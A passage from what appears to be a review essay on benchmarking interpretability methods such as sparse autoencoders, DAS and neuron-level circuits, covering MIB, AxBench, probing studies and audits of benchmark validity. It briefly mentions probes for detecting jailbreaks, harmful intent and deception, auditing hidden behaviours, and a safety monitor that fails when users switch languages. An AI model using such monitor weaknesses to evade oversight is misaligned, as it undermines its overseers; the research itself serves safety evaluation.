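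The comparison favors DAS in one respect. A researcher using DAS has to name the variable beforehand and supply examples of it, whereas an SAE learns its dictionary without this information. SAEs might still be useful for suggesting variables nobody had thought of, but MIB cannot measure this.

Scores averaged over layers are more informative here than the score at the best layer. For the colour questions, copying the whole activation works 100% of the time at Gemma-2's best layer, presumably because the activation by then holds little that matters except the answer. So a perfect score at that layer doesn't show that a method can isolate the answer from other information.

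Low scores are also hard to interpret. No method does well on the carry in Gemma-2, perhaps because none of them can find it, or perhaps because Gemma-2 doesn't add numbers by carrying. Nikankin and colleagues had argued that language models do arithmetic with "a bag of heuristics" rather than a real algorithm. Unlike the compiled networks, an ordinary language model isn't guaranteed to contain the variable being tested for, so MIB's scores depend on both the method and the hypothesis. If one method succeeds where another fails, it is probably the better method, but if they all fail, it is unclear whether the fault lies with the methods or the hypothesis.

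### The 2025 competition

BlackboxNLP, a yearly workshop on interpreting language models, ran the open competition on MIB in 2025. Three teams entered the circuit track, and one of them included two of the organisers, Arad and Belinkov. Only one team entered the causal variable track, and most of its members were also on a second circuit team.

On the circuit track, the entries mostly improved existing methods. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined several of them. Their strongest version averages the scores of three gradient methods with those of a slower method that learns which connections to keep. On the names task, it raised the best CPR from 2.30 to 2.43 for GPT-2 and from 1.63 to 1.88 for Qwen-2.5. On colour questions with Qwen-2.5, it raised the best CPR from 1.16 to 1.19, but the private test set for that task has only 50 questions,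 so the gain could be due to chance. They submitted results for only these three model-task pairs, which cover the two smallest models.

Nikankin and colleagues looked at how to choose connections after scoring them. The same connection could seem helpful in one sample of prompts and harmful in another, so they recalculated the scores on many resamples and dropped connections whose scores kept changing sign. This gave some of the best CMD scores. With Llama on the colour questions, however, their CMD was 0.45, worse than the 0.09 for plain attribution patching. The remaining entry traced whole paths from input to output instead of single connections. It did well on GPT-2 but badly on Qwen-2.5, where its CPR on names was 0.35. Arad and colleagues found that the best method depended on the metric. They did not compare running times, which would matter to anyone choosing a method for a large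 model.

Hirlimann and colleagues entered two nonlinear extensions of DAS in the causal variable track. During training, the simpler one passes the features through a curved function, and the other also adds a small neural network. With Llama, the simpler version raised the country score from 58 to 70 and the continent score from 75 to 84, but it scored 53 on the carry, against 54 for ordinary DAS. The version with the neural network did about as well as the simpler one on cities and gained a few points on some of the multiple-choice variables.

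Arad and colleagues warn that gains like these may be misleading. A rotation can only relabel directions already in the activation, but a more flexible featurizer can do calculations of its own. If an activation still holds the digits of 17 + 25, the featurizer could work out the carry from them and learn to edit the activation so that the network outputs 32, the sum without the carry. The intervention would succeed even though the network had never computed a carry at that point. Open Philanthropy's guide for applicants pointed out the same problem with flexible probes, but it is worse here because people usually treat a successful intervention as stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy. The organisers cite research arguing that nonlinear featurizers can locate almost any feature, including ones the model does not have, and call for more controls.

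One such control is to apply the same method to a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of random networks. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a statistical error made a dead salmon appear to show social emotions. The paper recommends treating an explanation as an estimate with a stated uncertainty and testing it against specific alternatives. MIB's leaderboard compares methods with random circuits and with copying the whole activation, but neither comparison would expose a featurizer that had itself learned the variable.

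A search found no second MIB competition in 2026. The call for papers from BlackboxNLP (2026) instead announces a special track for reproducing established interpretability results, and encourages authors to include random baselines and report effect sizes. Several of the same people, including Arad, Belinkov and Mueller, organise the workshop. They may have decided that the field needs better checks on existing findings more than another competition for higher scores, but the call doesn't say why there is no MIB round.

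### Neurons as an alternative to SAEs

MIB's result on SAEs came out before a series of 2026 papers that defended the neuron as a unit of analysis. The two findings are not the same, because MIB uses "neuron" for any entry of any internal list of numbers, such as the residual stream, while the 2026 papers use it for a unit inside a feed-forward layer, just after the nonlinear function.

Arora and colleagues tested whether the distinction matters by looking for circuits that make verbs agree with their subjects in Llama-3.1 8B, as in "the parents are". Circuits made of a feed-forward layer's inner neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the entries of the same layer's output. This is probably because the nonlinear function acts on each inner neuron separately, which makes the network's features more likely to line up with the neurons, while the layer's output mixes the neurons.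 With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both disabling tests, including the one that MIB omits.

Earlier comparisons had often used the mixed outputs as the baseline, which made SAEs look more useful than they were. MIB's raw entries are likewise a weak baseline, because nothing in a network's design encourages individual entries of the residual stream to mean anything. This makes it more surprising that SAE latents failed to beat them. But that failure isn't evidence that the raw entries are readable, because a mask can select many entries that make no sense individually and still exchange the variable successfully.

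The evidence on readability comes from other experiments. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had been wrong to blame superposition for neurons that seem to mix unrelated concepts. He counts a neuron's strong positive and strong negative activations as separate "poles". From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related ones. The apparently arbitrary mixtures were often extensions of a single idea. For example, one neuron that detected the letter pair "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that pair. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job.

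Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar view at Anthropic in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by examining what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1 fires for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for John, the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs cover two unrelated subjects, but in both cases it adds the name "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

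These findings make it harder to justify an SAE as a necessary first step, but they don't make a whole model easy to understand. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, found that silencing the weakest 92% of activations in one model's expert layers raised its loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit to 23 models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. The smallest Gemma 3 model needs about 14,000 per token and the largest about 286,000. That is far too many for a person to read, even if nearly all of those neurons have one clear function.

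Circuits for a single question are smaller but still need a lot of sorting. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues found 257 important neurons, then picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and grouped them by hand. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state, as expected. Suppressing any of the six groups except "state" changed the model's top answer. An obvious next step would be to enter masks over inner neurons on MIB's causal variable track, where they could be compared with SAE latents and DAS on the same variables.

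### Beyond names and sums

MIB's causal tests are relevant to safety in principle. Someone who wants to remove a dangerous tendency needs to know which parts of the model produce it, and a readable description of a latent can't show this. The tests' practical relevance is limited because MIB's tasks all have short, definite answers and prompts that can each be paired with a matching counterfactual.

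Matched pairs are much harder to make for deception. The two prompts would have to differ only in whether the model has a reason to deceive, and the researcher would need to know that it deceives in one case and not the other. Matched pairs are hard to make even for ordinary data. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit research, describes them as the practical bottleneck that has kept most of the field on a few standard tasks. Its templates turn existing question-and-answer sets into pairs, which helps with structured data but less with open-ended conversation.

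There may be ways to do without pairs, and one experiment has reduced the dependence on them. Arora and colleagues repeated their verb experiment with only the original sentences, estimating each neuron's importance relative to an activation of zero. The circuits were still small and faithful, but the researchers needed the singular and plural verbs to score them.

The causal variable track also requires someone to write down a hypothesis about how the model computes its answer. For addition, the hypothesis can use the carrying taught at school, but nobody has a diagram of how a model would pursue a hidden goal. MIB's highest-scoring method for causal variables needs a precise hypothesis and plenty of examples, so it may not remain the best method where both are missing. An SAE or a set of readable neurons could be more useful there, despite a lower score.

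In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons without using labelled examples. These neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, but they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. MIB doesn't test for that kind of usefulness, so a method could rank low on its leaderboard and still be a good choice for an auditor who doesn't yet know what to look for.

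## Comparisons with simpler methods on practical tasks

Someone who wants to detect harmful requests or change how a model behaves can usually do it without an SAE, by writing a better prompt, fine-tuning the model on examples, or training an ordinary probe. Researchers call these alternatives baselines. SAEBench and MIB mostly compare interpretability methods with each other, so a method can rank first on either and still be no more useful than a baseline.

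The comparison also has to be fair. If researchers spend months on an SAE and an afternoon on a simpler method, the SAE may do better only because of the extra effort. In three studies from early 2025 with more carefully prepared baselines, SAEs did worse than simpler methods.

### Steering and detection in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering and concept detection at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes descriptions of the latents in Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope SAEs, so each concept had a latent that was supposed to represent it. This should have helped the SAEs.

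For each concept, the training set had 72 texts that a language model wrote to express the concept and 72 ordinary texts. The test texts included hard cases that used a word related to the concept in a different sense. The detection score (AUC) measures how reliably a method ranks texts with the concept above texts without it, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking.

For steering, the model answered ordinary instructions while the researchers pushed it towards a concept. A language model judge then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The score combines the three ratings:

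```
score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)
```

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 have a harmonic mean of 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. If any rating is zero, the overall score is zero, as it is for a model that just repeats "bridge, bridge, bridge".

Difference-in-means is the simplest of the activation methods. It subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and uses the result as a direction. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues invented, learns a single direction for both tasks. LoRA and LoReFT are cheap forms of fine-tuning. These are the averages over the four layers:

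| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen using the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

The SAEs seem to do worse at detection mostly because of bad descriptions. When Wu and colleagues used the training texts to pick the latent, its score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But this uses the same labelled examples as a probe, so the SAE loses the advantage of not needing them. A classifier that only counted words did about as well, which suggests the test texts were fairly easy to tell apart.

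The ordinary probe was among the best methods at detection and among the worst at steering, so success at one task is weak evidence of success at the other. Prompting scores also rose with model size, from about 0.7 on the 2B model to 1.07 on the 9B model, while SAE scores hardly changed.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Neuronpedia's descriptions are often shallow and that this partly explains the SAEs' poor results. The steering test also suits prompting, because developers train chat models to do what a prompt asks. Steering would matter more for safety if a model ignored its instructions or a user had found a way around them, and AxBench does not test either case. (Open Philanthropy helped to fund this study too.)

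### Choosing better latents

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, attribute much of SAEs' poor steering performance to how researchers choose latents. A latent that activates on text about a concept may do little to make the model write about it. To find latents that affect the output, they list the 20 tokens that each latent's direction promotes most. They then amplify the latent while the model processes the prompt "In my experience," and measure how much more likely those tokens become.

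One latent with a high score on this test promoted words for hair, and steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. Another latent fired strongly on the word "primary" but scored close to zero. Amplifying it had no useful effect, and eventually the model's output degenerated into repeating "school". Few latents were good for both detecting concepts in the input and steering the output, and those that affected the output were mostly in later layers.

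Arad and colleagues then ran AxBench on Gemma-2-9B, keeping only latents above a threshold:

| Average steering score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues' run without the filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, with the strictest filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is true relative to the original study. Compared with their own unfiltered run, the filter raised the score by 86% at one layer and 21% at the other. They suggest that different instructions or variation in the judge may explain the rest of the improvement.

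The filtered averages also leave out every concept whose latent failed the filter, whereas Wu and colleagues scored prompting and LoRA on all the concepts. In a separate sample of latents, a threshold ten times more lenient than the strictest one removed about 60%. The filter doesn't help someone steer towards a concept that has no good latent. The reply does show that the original study underrated the best latents, and the filter needs no labelled examples, but even the selected latents scored only about half as high as prompting.

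A year later, in a second reply titled *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the Neuronpedia descriptions with tags that people had attached to Stack Exchange posts. They looked for latents that fired in posts with a given tag, such as "baseball", and kept the best matches. For several forums, steering with these latents scored about as well on AxBench as LoRA had, though still below prompting.

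However, the LoRA score came from the original study's concepts. Prompting did better on the simpler tags than on the old descriptions, so LoRA might have done better on them too. Jørgensen and Hansen also tested only concepts for which they had already found a promising latent. They call steering with latents "controlled damage" to the model and think it is more useful for checking what a latent means than for use in products.

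*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that using more latents doesn't reliably improve steering. Performance levelled off or got worse as the number of latents grew, because some highly ranked latents had little effect or pushed the output in the wrong direction.

Activation steering can beat prompting on this benchmark. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) did so at layer 20 of both Gemma-2 models, with a method that learns to mimic a prompt's effect on the activations. The method also beat SAEs, so its success is evidence for steering activations but not for using an SAE to do it.

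### Probes on 113 datasets

SAEs have a better chance of helping with detection when good training data are hard to get. An SAE has already learned its latents from a large amount of text, so a classifier that uses them might need fewer examples. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a named athlete plays basketball or whether a headline appeared on the front page. SAEBench later adopted these tasks for its sae-probes metric.

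Their main experiments used Gemma-2-9B. They chose the latents for each SAE probe much as SAEBench does, but used 16 or 128 of them. The baselines were five kinds of classifier trained on the raw activations, from logistic regression (the usual linear probe) to small neural networks.

Anyone who tries enough SAEs will eventually find one that beats other methods on the test data by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a practitioner who tries every available method, picks the one that does best on validation data, and only then scores it on the test data. They compared practitioners with and without SAE probes. With up to 1,024 training examples per task, the practitioner with SAE probes picked one for 14 of the 113 tasks and got a slightly lower average score than the other practitioner as a result.

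They then made the tasks harder in four ways:

| Difficulty | What changed | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | Positive examples made up 5% to 95% of the data | No average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels were flipped | No average gain |
| Shifted data | Test texts for eight tasks were translated or altered | Often worse than logistic regression |

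With noisy labels and shifted data, the validation set no longer resembles the test set, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

One latent failed when the data shifted from English to French. It detected mentions of living rooms with an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French, because it did not fire on the French phrase at all. A safety monitor with the same weakness would miss a harmful request if the user switched languages.

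Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE classifiers on one task. Their classifier used latents from the whole text, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the SAE probe use the whole text, its share of wins rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when they also gave the baseline a good way to use the whole text. In a follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they say that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once they found a strong baseline. They had "really wanted SAEs to win", which makes the negative result more convincing.

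Kantamneni and colleagues admit that probing is a proxy metric. Even a dictionary of the model's true features might help a classifier only slightly, so the result doesn't prove that SAEs have failed to find those features.

### Harmful intent on unfamiliar data

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a set of negative results on a task more closely related to safety. They trained probes on Gemma-2-9B to detect whether a user wanted help with something harmful. Some prompts included jailbreaks, which are tricks to get a model to comply. Others contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as a word count.

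The researchers trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, which included jailbreaks and innocent requests absent from the training data. They expected SAEs to do better on the test prompts. An ordinary probe uses the whole activation and could learn accidental differences between the two kinds of training prompt, while a probe limited to a few latents might use only the main concepts.

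Instead, the ordinary probe generalized better, with an AUC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Single latents did not fit even the training data well. A probe with about 20 latents was nearly perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

The baseline scored 0.999, so an SAE could hardly have beaten it, but it could have come close. Smith and colleagues consider several reasons why it didn't, including that the SAE may have missed the relevant concepts and that the model may not represent harmful intent as a combination of a few concepts. In the second case, the SAE could be working as designed and still be unsuited to this task.

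Sam Marks, who helped to develop SHIFT, objected in the comments that the experiment did not really test SAEs. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not generalise better than an ordinary probe, because the experiment also assumes that classifiers generalise better when they use only a few concepts. In his view, a fair test would have people read the latents and decide which ones the classifier may use, as they do in SHIFT.

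This is a reasonable objection, since nobody in the experiment made use of the latents being readable. But SHIFT now has a strong baseline too, which is simply deleting gendered words. Marks acknowledges that this does well on the biographies task, and he is less confident as a result that SHIFT will work on harder ones. He still thinks the general approach could help in the unlabelled cases it was designed for.

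This experiment was one of several reasons Smith and colleagues gave basic SAE research a lower priority. They also cited the results of Wu, Kantamneni and Farrell and their colleagues, known flaws in SAEs such as absorption, and a finding by Apollo Research that ordinary probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour. They reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find convincing tasks on which SAEs beat baselines. They kept SAEs as one tool among others and said they were not claiming that SAEs are useless.

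### Finding concepts nobody had specified

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept these results but argue that they apply to only one way of using SAEs. In AxBench and the probing studies, the researcher names a concept and the method has to detect it or steer towards it. Peng and colleagues think SAEs are better suited to finding concepts the researcher doesn't know in advance, such as what makes people click on a headline.

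Their main example with baselines is a study of that question, also led by Movva. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, picked the latents that best predicted clicks, and had a language model describe them. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model directly or using older text-analysis methods, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

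Unreliable latents also do less harm in this kind of work. Once a latent has led researchers to suspect that headlines about protests get more clicks, they can label the headlines themselves and check. It doesn't matter if the latent missed some of them, whereas it would in a safety monitor.

The headline study provides evidence about headlines but little about how a language model works internally. In a example more relevant to safety, Movva and colleagues applied SAEs to data on which chatbot answers people prefer, which developers use in training, and found that people often preferred toxic answers. Peng and colleagues also cite Anthropic research on a model writing a rhyming couplet. Using a close relative of SAEs, the researchers found that a "rabbit" latent was active before the model began the line ending in that word. Follow-up interventions supported the idea that the model had planned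 the rhyme.

Discoveries made with interpretability methods should also be compared with what simpler methods can find. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that fired on ungrammatical text, which made them suspect that a standard grammar dataset contained many wrong labels. They had three language models vote on 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority disagreed with a quarter of the labels. They later found that they could identify the same errors with logistic regression, although the latent was more accurate on the mislabelled sentences.

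In another dataset, the researchers used a latent for punctuation to discover that AI-written texts ended with a full stop more often than human ones. They could also have learned this from the ordinary probe, which responded most to punctuation when run on 2.8 million tokens of other text.

Smith and colleagues similarly noticed, from a latent for question marks, that only their harmless prompts contained questions. They doubt they would have noticed this with ordinary probes alone. They fixed such differences before running the final comparison, so the SAE probably improved the baseline that outperformed it. An SAE also separates clues that an ordinary probe blends into one direction.

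Peng and colleagues' distinction fits the evidence fairly well, but they drew it after the results were known. The two uses are also easy to combine. Someone could use an SAE to discover an unexpected concept, label some examples and then train an ordinary probe to detect it. Peng and colleagues accept that people who care mainly about known concepts, for example in steering, may see no reason in their argument to do more SAE research.

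### Newer models and SAEs

The three studies of early 2025 relied mainly on Gemma 2. Google DeepMind has since released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs and related tools for the Gemma 3 models. A search found no evidence that these SAEs beat prompting at steering or ordinary probes at detection, so it is unclear whether SAEs still trail these simpler methods on newer models.

On Gemma 2, the gap between SAEs and simpler methods has narrowed for steering with selected latents but not closed. For detection, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) compared methods on eight text-classification datasets with Gemma-2-2B, and SAE latents never did better than the raw activations. A slower method, which searches for the best sparse combination for each activation instead of using an encoder, beat the ordinary probe on six of the eight datasets. Its average advantage was only 0.2 percentage points,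 and the paper has a corrigendum, so this is weak evidence that sparse methods now match ordinary probes.

*Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) reports that sparse features improve steering of the kind of thinking a text shows, such as remembering or evaluating. Its method scored highest on AxBench's scale for five of six kinds. On one of them, it scored 0.950, compared with 0.907 for a version without sparse features. Both versions alter activations, so the result supports sparse features over dense ones but does not show that either beats a prompt.

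Some researchers are also testing sparse methods where an ordinary probe isn't an option. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) trains SAEs only on activations from safe prompts and treats unusual activations as a warning. It covers six models, including Gemma 4 26B. A probe needs harmful examples to learn from, so the relevant baselines are other anomaly detection methods.

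The model's own neurons are another baseline. Gemma Scope 2 includes transcoders, which are like SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compares transcoders with the feed-forward layers they imitate and concludes that many of their latents are "neurons in disguise". If so, researchers could get much of the same information without training a transcoder.

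### What reconstruction and sparsity predict

These studies give several reasons not to judge an SAE's usefulness by its reconstruction quality at a given L0. Arad and colleagues nearly doubled the steering score at one layer by choosing among the latents of a single SAE. Its reconstruction quality and L0 stayed the same, so neither could have predicted the difference. Both measure the whole SAE, whereas a user usually depends on one or a few latents.

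An SAE's reconstructions can also have a small average error and still lose important information. Smith and colleagues trained an ordinary probe to detect harmful intent from an SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. The probe's AUC fell by only 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so the SAE had lost information that mattered mainly on unfamiliar prompts.

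Sparsity is no better a guide to performance on practical tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues got better probes from less sparse SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen found that L0 made little difference to steering, although earlier research had suggested a low L0 helped.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether newer SAE designs were better for probing, using eight designs from October 2023 to December 2024. Probing performance rose slightly with newer designs, but the trend was not statistically significant. Researchers may keep optimising reconstruction partly because they can measure it precisely. Chanin found that no other SAEBench metric distinguishes between SAEs as clearly.

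Smith and colleagues recommend that SAE researchers spend much less time on small gains in reconstruction and more on the flaws that limit SAEs in practice. They call the Matryoshka SAE an encouraging example because it greatly reduces absorption. It was also the newest of the eight designs compared on probing, so fixing a known flaw has not yet clearly made SAEs better at detecting concepts.

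## Audits of the benchmarks themselves

A benchmark score is reliable if researchers get nearly the same result each time they run the test on the same SAE, and valid if it measures what they want to know. Averaging repeated runs makes a noisy score more reliable but not more valid. Reconstruction scores are very reliable, but they aren't always a valid measure of how well an SAE recovers features. In SynthSAEBench, the Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but poor feature recovery.

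One way to check a benchmark's validity is to run it on something that ought to score badly. If that thing scores well, a high score can't be good evidence of whatever the benchmark was supposed to detect.

### SAEs for networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three random versions of each. One version had the model's weights from before training. The other two had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, but one of these kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens when they enter the network.

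To create a case that any sensible metric should reject, they also gave the trained model a new random embedding each time a token occurred, so two occurrences of "dog" had unrelated embeddings.

Heap and colleagues scored interpretability with fuzzing, a test in which a language model reads a description of a latent and judges whether the right tokens are marked in a passage. Scores were near chance with the fresh random embeddings, but the random networks scored about as well as the trained one in many settings, especially among the larger models. Explained variance was often similar too. Loss recovered isn't useful for this comparison, because a random network predicts text very badly whatever one does to its activations. Karvonen and colleagues had noticed much the same similarity between random and trained networks on Pythia-1B when they built SAEBench, and Heap and colleagues found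 it across a range of model sizes and ways of randomising the weights.

One latent in the middle of the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model suggests why. It fired on the word "trainers" in passages about tennis coaches, medical training equipment and running shoes. A language model can easily describe this latent and predict when it will fire. But the latent only detects a word in the text, and it can do so in an untrained network because the network still carries each word's embedding from layer to layer.

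Heap and colleagues found a measure that did separate trained networks from random ones. They calculated the entropy of each latent's activity across tokens, which is zero if the latent fires on only one token and rises as its activity spreads over more tokens. In trained models, entropy rose in the later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract things. In random networks it stayed lower. Only the trained model had latents that fired on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well. High entropy alone is not a good sign, since it was also high in the case with fresh random embeddings.

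The researchers conclude that a high average interpretability score doesn't show that an SAE has found something the network learned. Other tests can show this, as the board reconstruction scores on the chess model did, and the researchers do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained networks. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because words are already sparse and meaningful before any network processes them, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare.

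### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues did the reverse, keeping the trained network and making part of the SAE random. They compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** each latent has a random direction that never changes, and training adjusts only when the latents fire.
- **Frozen encoder:** random weights determine what each latent responds to, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the directions.
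- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move during training, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

The soft-frozen version was included because SAEs seemed to reconstruct well before their directions had moved much. After 5% of training, most of one SAE's directions were still close to where they started, but it already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end of training.

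The best frozen SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing, which is the RAVEL test. Korznikov and colleagues describe this as matching the trained SAEs, but the figures come from different baselines. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, at an L0 of 160:

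| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder came close to the fully trained SAEs on sparse probing but did badly on RAVEL, and the soft-frozen decoder did the opposite. Across two language models, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. Those counts include some weaker versions of the baselines. But each SAE had only three runs, so a difference that wasn't significant may still have been real.

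Some of the ties on RAVEL are also uninformative. At a later layer of Gemma-2-2B and in Llama-3-8B, every SAE, trained or frozen, scored between 0.48 and 0.53. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because its Cause score would be near 0 and its Isolation score near 1. The edits therefore probably rarely worked for any of these SAEs.

The soft-frozen result is the most surprising, since the directions are supposed to be nearly random. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within the permitted range of any of the 73,728 random directions is below 10⁻³¹⁵. But a latent can stay within this range and still learn a good deal:

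```
direction = 0.8 × (random start) + 0.6 × (learned part),   where 0.8² + 0.6² = 1
```

The learned part can point straight at a feature, which gives the latent a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with it. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the researchers raised the required similarity with the random direction to 0.95, which still leaves room for a learned part of 0.31, the RAVEL score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. The result shows that an SAE can score high with directions that point only partly at the features they stand for, but it doesn't show that random directions are enough for causal editing.

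A control that Chanin ran in 2026 gives a simpler explanation for the frozen decoder's good probing score. Chanin shuffled the directions among the latents of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent fired as before but added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. The RAVEL score fell from 0.70 to 0.29, but sparse probing and automated interpretability scores hardly changed, because both depend only on when latents fire. Freezing the directions therefore affects those two scores only through training.

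The frozen encoder is a better control for these tests, and it did worse. Only about 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7. Its probing score was 0.64, still well above the 0.50 expected from guessing. With tens of thousands of random latents to choose from, researchers will find some that happen to correlate with almost any concept.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested four SAE designs on their artificial activations, which were made from 3,200 known directions. In the more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

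Given how the frequencies were distributed, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings, so an SAE can reconstruct most of an activation while missing nearly every rare feature. This would be a serious weakness for safety work, where the behaviour of interest may be rare.

The researchers present these findings as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs. They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design train the three baselines alongside it, repeat the runs, and report the gap on each metric separately. Each SAE takes about 12 hours of computing on one graphics card, so this would add considerable computing time, but it would make the scores much easier to interpret.

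### How much the scores vary by chance

Chanin, one of SAEBench's authors, audited six of its metrics in May 2026: sparse probing, sae-probes, automated interpretability, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. The audit left out absorption, which is meant to diagnose one flaw, and unlearning, which needs chat models.

Chanin first checked for noise by running each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, with a different random seed each time. The seed affects choices such as which latents the test samples. Because the SAE was the same in every run, any differences between the scores came from the test.

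These runs give a minimum reliable difference, the gap between two SAEs' scores that would be too large to blame on chance at the usual 95% level. If one score has a standard deviation of s, the difference between two has a standard deviation of √2 × s. With plenty of runs, one would multiply this by 1.96. Because s comes from only five runs and is itself uncertain, the multiplier is 2.776:

```
minimum reliable difference = 2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 × s

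TPP, deleting the top 50 latents:  3.93 × 0.021 ≈ 0.083
```

The SAE's average score on that version of TPP was 0.094. A second SAE would have to score almost twice as much, or almost zero, for a single run of each to show a difference.

| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
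| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, top 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, Cause only | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| TPP, top 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

RAVEL's overall score is steady even though the two scores it combines are noisy. Their errors seem to cancel out, presumably because a run that edits more aggressively changes more of the intended facts but also more of the facts it should leave unchanged.

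Researchers can reduce noise in the test by averaging repeated runs. By Chanin's formula, running the test five times on each SAE would lower the multiplier from 3.93 to about 1.5 and the threshold for TPP to about 0.03. (The paper gives the multiplier as 1.0, which leaves out a factor of √2.) Two SAEs of the same design can also differ because of chance in training, and averaging out those differences requires training more SAEs.

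### Whether the scores track known answers

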